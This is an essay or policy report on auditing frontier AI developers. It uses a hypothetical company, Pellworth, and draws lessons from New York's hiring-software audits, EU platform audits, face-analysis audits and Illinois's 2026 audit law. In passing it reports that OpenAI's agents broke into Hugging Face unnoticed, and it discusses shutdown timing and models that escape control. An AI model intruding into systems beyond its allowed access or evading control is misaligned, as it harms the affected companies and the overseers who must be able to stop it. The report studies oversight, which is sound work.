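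Stricter independence rules would make the shortage of auditors worse. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a rule could force it to choose between them. If there were five qualified auditors and five developers, each auditor would have one client and none would be free to recheck another's work. If only two or three auditors were eligible, Pellworth could also predict a random draw fairly easily and could be friendly to all of them.

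The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase in the rules, but not to let companies choose their own auditors. Even with only three auditors, a random draw prevents Pellworth from picking the most lenient one every year.

Much of the work also doesn't require rare skills. An ordinary accountant or security specialist can compare the date of a test with the date of first use, or count the people who can copy the weights. There are many such people, and most have never worked for an AI company. But AI experts are needed to judge whether a test was any good or a risk was acceptable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations form consortia or subcontract work outside their expertise. An accounting firm with no ties to the industry could then lead the audit and hire METR or Apollo for the technical parts, so that the people closest to Pellworth would not make the final decision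 on what goes in the report.

Steady funding would also increase the supply of experts. Few researchers will build a career on six-week pilots that a company can decline to renew, but more might enter the field if a levy guaranteed several years of work. Training them takes time, though, and the developers will try to hire them too.

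## What the company is measured against

Suppose Pellworth has an independent auditor with full access and a proper budget. The verdict still depends on what the auditor is trying to find out:

- **Compliance:** did Pellworth do what it said it would do?
- **Controls:** are its internal controls good enough to make sure it keeps doing so?
- **Adequacy:** are its safeguards strong enough for the danger?

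Suppose Pellworth has promised that an engineer will read every alert from an unattended model within 72 hours. The auditor checks last year's 300 alerts and finds that an engineer read each one in time, so Pellworth complied. The auditor then examines how Pellworth made sure the alerts were read. The controls are sound if software assigns each alert to someone on duty and phones a manager if it is still unread after 48 hours. They are weak if Pellworth relies on one conscientious engineer to read all the alerts in her own inbox, because it could break its promise when she falls ill.

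But an AI agent can break into another company's computers in an afternoon. Pellworth can pass the checks on compliance and controls even if its safeguard would let an intruder work undisturbed for three days.

### Why vague promises are easier to keep

A company that writes its own criteria can avoid a bad finding by behaving better or by promising less. If Pellworth changes its promise from testing each model "before internal use" to testing it "at appropriate stages of development", it can skip the early tests, keep the $40 million and still get a clean report. A more skilled auditor or a larger fine won't help, because there is no breach to find or punish. Fines for breaking the framework also make vague wording more attractive.

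*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) warns that checking very vague commitments can turn into box-ticking. Companies do face some pressure to be specific. Their frameworks are public, so customers and employees can see when one contains no real commitments, and governments can demand more detail. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing its AI law.

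A company can also rewrite a precise promise, as DuPont did when it raised its own limit for PFOA. Anthropic published five versions of its safety framework between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its older policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

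In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. Both points seem fair, but the change also means that an auditor who checks only compliance can no longer hold Anthropic to the more demanding column.

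OpenAI is changing its rules too. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its Preparedness Framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). By then it had early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The new version may well be stricter, but it could also loosen the rules just as they are about to apply, so an auditor should judge each decision by the version in force when it was made and list what changed afterwards.

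The auditor also has to know which document to audit the company against. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law and the EU's code of practice. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. An audit limited to the documents written to meet legal requirements could miss a promise broken elsewhere.

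### Which clauses an auditor could test

Both companies' current frameworks mix clauses that an auditor could check in an hour with clauses that hardly anyone could prove a company had broken.

| Clause | Could an auditor test it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Yes, from the publication dates |
| Anthropic will share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Yes, from the list of people with access |
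| Anthropic should make a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes in its safeguards from significantly raising risk | Barely; almost any effort could count as strong |
| OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable | Yes, that the document exists and when staff wrote it; whether it is right is a question of adequacy |
| OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels | Only if its own staff recorded that the risk was too high |

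Even a clause that depends on judgement may contain something an auditor can check. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability partly by "holistic judgment", which an auditor can dispute but not disprove. But OpenAI also says that it decides before testing which scores will serve as a warning. An auditor can check when staff recorded those scores, and a date after the test would be a clear finding against the company.

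A more recent claim is even easier to check. OpenAI can stop a model's output in research runs within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. To test this, an auditor needs only permission to give the instruction and a way to time the response.

A precise promise can still be inadequate. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the instruction, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face while it was happening. One goal marked complete in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Staff sent the report to the company's leaders on March 29, 2026. An auditor could confirm that in minutes without learning whether the safeguards improved.

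Homewood and colleagues suggest two ways to make promises testable. The company can state the conditions under which it must act, such as when it must consult outside experts, instead of saying that it "may" consult them. Or it can translate each broad aim into controls that an auditor can mark yes or no. In their example, the aim is to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to watch over the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and meeting after each release.

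This gives an auditor much more to check, but Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to choose the controls. Pellworth could satisfy a control by holding a meeting after every release, even if it decided nothing there. The auditor should therefore help choose the controls, or at least report when the company could follow all of them and still not meet the aim.

### Are auditors ready?

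In May 2026, while Illinois legislators were considering the bill that now requires audits from 2028, the technology trade association NetChoice asked them to remove the audit requirement. The bill required auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models, that nobody certifies auditors, and that there is no established method. NetChoice argued that companies would therefore risk fines of up to $3 million for failing to obtain an audit that nobody knew how to perform. It suggested that the state first study whether the necessary standards and auditors could exist in time.

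NetChoice's strongest argument concerns the bill's ban on deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. NetChoice asked whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable, or 0.01%. Putting a number in the law would not solve the problem, because no existing test can distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.01% chance, so an auditor who certified either would be guessing.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the law requires auditors to check only whether a developer followed its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. The Center also argues that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. This is a good answer on feasibility, but it gives up some of what the public might want from an audit. The Center concedes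 that nobody can meaningfully audit vague commitments, and it wants other states to set real standards for what a framework must contain.

It is less clear who would do the work. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that no profession yet combines accounting firms' skill in checking a company against stated controls with AI evaluators' skill in testing models. The Malackowskis, who run an AI assurance company and would gain from demand for audits, don't consider this a flaw in the law. They compare it to the early days of electricity, when an insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 and a profession developed later. But in their account, people learn to measure a technology before the profession forms, and NetChoice could reply that people have not yet learned to measure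 AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also judge whether companies' promises are adequate. Their best argument is that the promises leave out whole kinds of harm. They compared the policies of developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and found that the policies fully covered only information security and partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour and social effects such as emotional dependence. The California and New York laws omit social effects. So a company could keep every promise in its framework while its chatbot harmed lonely teenagers.

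Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for judging adequacy. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same safeguard, and Pellworth could look for the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw criteria from laws, standards, good practice and expert advice, and settle on them before seeing the results. Pellworth could then object to a criterion openly, and a second auditor could apply the same one.

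The lack of standards is a serious problem for anyone who has to certify that a model is safe. It matters much less when an auditor is checking whether Pellworth tested a model before staff used it, which only requires comparing two dates. An auditor also doesn't need an agreed scientific threshold to point out that 72 hours is too long to leave an intrusion alert unread.

So a law could sensibly begin with compliance and controls, and require auditors to name every clause that was too vague to test. Homewood and colleagues recommend something similar for voluntary reviews. Pellworth would still avoid a finding of breach by writing "at appropriate stages", but its customers would read in the audit report that the promise was too vague to test.

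### What the existing standards require

Several standards already give auditors something to work with, although they differ in whether a company can fail.

| Document | What it covers | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the American agency NIST | Voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks | No; each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate |
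| ISO 42001, an international standard | How an organisation manages AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | Yes, for the management system; a certifier can refuse a certificate, but the company sets its own limits on risk |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | How developers assess and limit severe risks | Partly; a developer has to define when risk is acceptable and keep to that, but it proposes the limit itself |
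| AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum | How outside evaluators work, including their independence and what they disclose about access and limits on publication | For the evaluation only; a dangerous model can receive an evaluation that meets the standard |

None of these documents sets a general limit on how dangerous a model may be. An ISO 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risk, but it provides little information about any particular model.

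An auditor learns even less from a looser connection to a standard. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, a claim that would be hard to disprove. By contrast, the company says its security programme is supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an accounting firm tests whether security controls worked over a period of months. Auditors therefore have more established outside criteria for weak security than for any other kind of misconduct.

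Governments could supply the missing limit for other risks. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals under which a government would set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies would work out how to meet it. Since nobody can measure a small chance of catastrophe directly, those bodies would have to translate the limit into things an auditor can observe, such as a score on a hacking test or the time it takes to stop a model. They would also have to revise these measures often. Albergotti (2026) worries in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that AI laws become outdated almost as soon as they pass, and a test score written into a statute would become outdated especially quickly.

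### How to word an audit opinion

An auditor's conclusion can be true and still mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state what the auditor examined, what they left out, how much confidence the work supports, what they concluded and why, and any reservations. If the company refused access to something, the report should say so.

Auditors in other fields distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. An auditor giving limited assurance does less checking and typically reports having found nothing to suggest that the company broke its rules. Reasonable assurance requires more thorough work, after which the auditor can state that the company followed its rules in all important respects. The two conclusions sound alike to a casual reader, but an auditor giving limited assurance may have found no violations only because they didn't look very hard.

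A useful opinion on Pellworth might read:

> We examined whether Pellworth tested its models before employees used them, as its safety framework requires. Pellworth gave us a list of the five models it trained this year, and we checked the test results and server logs for all five. It tested four on time and the fifth two weeks late. We did not search for models missing from the list. We could not determine whether Pellworth provided "appropriate" monitoring, because its framework does not define the term. We did not assess whether its tests or safeguards are adequate.

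The late test is an exception, meaning a specific departure from the criteria. The sentence on monitoring neither passes nor fails, and an auditor under pressure will be tempted to omit it or count it as a pass.

Suppose Pellworth tested all five models on time, so there is no exception to report. Its marketing department announces that "independent auditors have confirmed our commitment to safe AI". The auditor confirmed no such thing, but the announcement will reach far more people than the opinion. Critics call it audit-washing when a company presents a narrow or shallow audit as proof that it is safe or responsible. Pellworth can do this even with an honest auditor, because it can choose an easy question and get a truthful clean opinion.

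Secrecy makes audit-washing easier. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies commonly advertise security certificates but show the underlying reports only to people who sign confidentiality agreements. Under the "minimalist" approach they outline for AI developers, a company announces that a review took place and publishes nothing else about it. They acknowledge that this gives outsiders very little assurance. It may still impress customers who assume that a company wouldn't mention a review it had failed.

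A clean opinion could give Pellworth more than good publicity. If victims sued for negligence, Pellworth's lawyers would certainly show the opinion to the court. If the judge treated compliance with a weak framework as proper care, the audit would have helped Pellworth pay less for the harm. The sentence saying that nobody assessed the safeguards would then be very important to the victims.

Audit contracts can prevent some of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes a summary, the auditor should attest that it is fair. Homewood and colleagues would let the reviewer write the summary. A contract could also forbid Pellworth from mentioning the audit in advertising without linking to the auditor's own statement of scope, and allow the auditor to correct a misleading claim in public without asking Pellworth first.

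## What earlier audit duties on algorithms and platforms achieved

New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In 2018, two researchers audited face-analysis products without asking the companies for permission. These audits examined ordinary commercial products, but they offer some evidence of how companies behave once someone checks their work.

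### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score job applicants or decide which ones advance. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor measure how the software treats each sex and race, and post a summary on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of a group that the software selects / share of the most-selected group that it selects

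If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software scores 0.3 complies by posting the result.

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents on behalf of imaginary job seekers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

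That is 5% and 3%, but the other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers software only if it plays a large part in the decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Suppose two employers use the same software. One gives its score a weight of 60%, while the other gives the score 40% and an interview 60%. Only the first needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. An exempt employer's website looks the same as the website of one that is breaking the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

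The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

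Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense for an employer. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and the city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants can hardly complain about software they have never heard of. Suppose hiding a bad audit carries a 10% chance of the maximum fine, while posting it adds a 5% chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case. The expected cost is then $54,750 for hiding the audit and $250,000 for posting it.

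The students searched only employers that typically hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships. A wider search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits but a similar pattern. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

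The audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants, which could change the result. Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected every one, the true ratio would be 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule.

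In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city agency's enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

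Nobody knows whether the law has made hiring fairer. Finding out would take figures from before and after the law for a representative group of employers, and the employers with the worst figures have the most reason not to publish them.

### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for platforms and search engines that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population every month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that these companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal products and harm to children. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

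Article 37 of the Act also requires them to have an independent audit every year. The auditor gives one of three opinions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Either of the last two must come with recommended improvements. Companies choose their own auditors. In the first round, published in late 2024, the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*.

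These auditors were not especially lenient. KPMG, which carries out some of the audits itself, reports in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) that 16 of 19 platforms (84%) received a negative overall opinion in the first round. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 because it includes qualified opinions, in which the auditor approves of the company's conduct apart from stated exceptions. In the second round, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion.

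A platform can fail overall because of a few individual duties, however, and the auditors were much stricter about some duties than others. These are KPMG's figures for three duties in the second round:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
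| Protect children's privacy and safety | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Take effective measures against systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can check the first duty by comparing the dates of reports and replies. The third duty matters more to the public, but checking it requires the auditor to decide which measures would be enough. Albert found that in the first round most auditors avoided that decision and checked only whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure.

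For example, platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature that could have a critical effect on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. They could have named a feature that a platform had launched without the assessment, but they would then have had to decide what counts as critical.

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked eight platforms' compliance with the rules on influencers' advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors apparently interpreted the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined all 19 first-round audits and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

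### Duties that auditors declined to judge

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating them. The audits were therefore least informative about the companies the regulator had most reason to suspect. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises auditors to withhold their opinion in many such cases, arguing that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about their own liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

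FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, did not follow this advice. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the systemic-risk duties. Among other things, it criticised X for not properly assessing how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation and advertising affected those risks.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the rules were still unclear and that the Commission, which was investigating it, might reach a different conclusion from FTI. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. According to KPMG's analysis, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty that year, but the overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

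X had the right to change auditors, and some European audit laws require companies to do so from time to time. X may also have fixed some of the problems FTI found, but BDO's audit does not show whether it fixed those involving duties still under investigation.

### Whether later rounds were better

From the first round to the second, the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, while the share of fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These shares exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform whose auditor switched from "negative" to "no conclusion" would have improved the overall figures without changing its conduct. The second round also included four new platforms.

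Audit opinions on the same platform can change sharply between rounds. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. Part of the change may come from how KPMG counted the opinions. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article.

Some platforms changed their practices, and several stopped showing advertisements to children altogether. In the first round of audits, between 13% and 25% of opinions on recommendation systems were negative, depending on the duty, and in the second round none were. The audits may have helped, but the platforms also faced a new law with large fines, and there is no comparison group of similar platforms that had the law without the audits. Results got worse on some duties, including telling people promptly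 about decisions, where the share of negative opinions rose from 15% to 43%.

The third round of reports is still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI found the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adult users' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but an auditor can only repeat its finding, and it is up to the Commission to force Pornhub to act.

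### What the Commission found for itself

In May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping when it should have used evidence about its own site. An independent testing organisation had bought products on Temu for the Commission. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child.

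The Commission's announcement also lists customs data and Temu's own documents among the evidence, but no audit. According to KPMG, Temu had not published one by December 2025. An auditor who only checked whether Temu had a documented risk assessment would have passed the company, even though buying the toys showed that the assessment was wrong.

In July, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, its largest fine under the Act so far, for failing to deal with illegal and unsafe products. The fine covers conduct until at least June 2025 (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The breaches concerned the duties on which AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, had given no opinion. In its own trials, the Commission found that AliExpress often promoted illegal products to shoppers before removing them (Retail Insight Network, *EU fines AliExpress €550m*). It also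 found that the company had failed to consider whether it had enough moderators for the amount of content. AliExpress calls the fine disproportionate and, DW (2026) reports, plans to appeal.

In December 2025, shortly after BDO's audit appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. Among other faults, X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data. The Commission had by then been investigating X for two years and had still not reached a decision on the systemic risks on which FTI had given its negative opinions. An annual audit could have given the public an answer much sooner if BDO had been willing to provide one.

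Under a settlement of some other concerns, the Commission also requires AliExpress to report regularly to an independent monitoring trustee. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, the trustee gives its views to the Commission at set times and whenever it notices an anomaly. The Commission therefore doesn't have to wait for the next yearly audit.

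Peers reports that the Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, so the audit duty now covers it. OpenAI will have to choose an auditor, who will face the same vague duties and the same question of what to do if the Commission opens an investigation.

### Naming companies that sold biased face analysis

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They needed no law or invitation because any customer could send the software pictures. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared the error rates by sex and skin colour. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

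Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
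| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Publicity seems the most likely reason, but this was not a randomised experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates, so those two companies may also have been improving, from a worse start. With only five companies, other differences between them could also explain part of the gap.

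Later events support this explanation. After the second audit named Amazon, the company released an updated version of its face-analysis software. When *Saving Face* (2020) tested several face-analysis tasks, Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps between groups on guessing a person's sex, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. *Saving Face* warns that companies may improve only on the tasks that outsiders test, so one embarrassing result may not make a company more careful in general.

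The companies also had commercial reasons to respond. They sold face analysis to other businesses, which have little use for a product that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women. These customers could now learn about the errors from the audit. The fix was probably also cheap compared with the $40 million Pellworth would have to spend on its tests. If Buolamwini and Gebru had exposed a harm that did not affect the companies' customers, naming the companies might have achieved much less.

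### Which audits changed conduct

| Audit | Who chose the auditor? | What did it find? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring software | The employer | Mostly good results, in the few audits that employers posted | Nobody can tell |
| The EU's platforms | The platform | Many failures in procedures, but few firm judgements about systemic risks | Somewhat, though the law and fines may explain it |
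| Face analysis | The researchers chose themselves | Large errors, with the companies' names attached | Yes, on the task they tested |

Local Law 144 came closest to producing only documents. Its lack of a pass mark can't fully explain this, because the face-analysis audit had no legal pass mark either. But Microsoft, unlike New York's employers, could not decide that the test didn't apply to it or keep the result off the internet. Buolamwini and Gebru also tested every company's product on the same photographs, so readers could see at once whose was worst. New York's employers used different data, and most applicants would struggle to find two audits to compare.

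Twitter's reaction to another public test fits this pattern. Outside researchers and the company's own staff both confirmed that its algorithm for cropping pictures favoured white faces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most image previews.

Audits can work without publicity. The polluting plants in Gujarat became cleaner when auditors reported the truth to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. In Europe, the Commission has similar power, but some auditors have withheld their opinion on the duties it was investigating. An audit law for AI could at least require auditors to publish the facts they found in such cases, even if the regulator draws the legal conclusion.

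None of these cases shows how well an audit works against a frontier developer that is hiding something. Google and Meta also develop advanced AI, but their audits under the Digital Services Act covered platforms that millions of people use and that journalists and researchers can examine themselves. Anyone could buy the face-analysis products. In New York, the employer's auditor usually had no direct access to the software vendor's systems, so a vendor could easily have hidden a great deal from the auditor.

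None of these studies could measure how much auditors miss, because that requires knowing what the company was hiding. The closest evidence is a small episode in FTI's audit of X. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, then failed to produce the assessment. FTI could report the gap because X had mentioned the document. If Pellworth never mentions its sixth model, the auditor won't know that any document is missing.

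## Laws and agreements that require audits of AI developers

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). NetChoice had objected in May to the bill's ban on deploying models with an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and legislators dropped the ban before Pritzker signed the bill.

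### Whom Illinois covers and who may audit them

The audit duty applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that meets the computing threshold is therefore covered if it belongs to a large technology company. The revenue condition exempts a start-up that has spent $2 billion on training but sold almost nothing, however capable its model.

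Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, including the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The duties to follow a published safety framework and to hire an auditor every year begin on January 1, 2028. A company that grows past the threshold later has 90 days to comply.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. Within these limits, the company can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and hire a different auditor the next year.

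The Act does not define "financial interest". If the term means owning shares, the rule would not have stopped Arthur Andersen from selling consulting to Enron while auditing it. Malackowski and Malackowski add that Illinois has no licence or registry for these auditors, and no board to discipline them.

### Whether the audit covers the whole Act

Law firms disagree about what the auditor has to check. Levi and colleagues at Skadden describe an audit of the company's compliance with the Act's obligations in general, as does Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and a guide by Wilson Sonsini describe an audit that covers only the Act's section on safety frameworks.

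The statute supports the narrower reading. The Illinois General Assembly put the audit duty in section 10 and required an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section". It repeated that phrase when it listed what the auditor must report. The rules on incident reporting are in section 15, those on registration with the state are in section 18, and most of the whistleblower rules are in section 20. The auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether Pellworth reported a serious incident within 72 hours.

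There is one decent argument for the broader reading. Section 17 lets a company comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. This condition makes more sense if the drafters thought their own audit covered incident reports. But this is only indirect evidence from another section, and the audit duty itself is worded clearly.

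Section 10 also covers more than its title, "Frontier AI framework", suggests. The auditor has to check whether the company:

- published a framework and followed it, including its rules on internal use and on the security of unreleased weights;
- reviewed the framework every year and published its reasons for any major change within 30 days;
- published a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments;
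- sent the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

Such an audit could catch Pellworth skipping its tests, misreporting a dangerous result or neglecting the security of its weights. It would probably miss harmful product design, such as a chatbot that harms lonely teenagers one at a time, because the Act uses California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. That threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control.

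The Act gives the auditor a right to see all necessary materials, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published, but no explicit right to interview employees or run tests on a model. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for model weights and some training methods, but if the auditor can't keep notes on when Pellworth ran its tests, nobody can later recheck the finding without starting again.

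### Who reads the Illinois report

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

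State officials can ask to see the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. DLA Piper confirms that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because under the Act, public records requests don't cover any that the state holds.

Suppose the auditor finds that Pellworth's staff used a model two weeks before its safety tests, and Pellworth redacts the dates as a trade secret. The attorney general can see that there was one material deviation but can't tell whether somebody filed a form late or skipped the tests. An unnecessary redaction breaks the law, but officials would struggle to prove that it was unnecessary without seeing the redacted text. They could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, if they already had enough evidence to bring one. The report would still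 exist, because Pellworth has to keep it for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that.

### What a breach costs in Illinois

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, though victims keep whatever rights they have under other laws. A company can be fined for failing to have an audit, publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework, and for making misleading statements about risk. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

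If an auditor reported a breach, the attorney general would still have to prove it in court, because an unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation.

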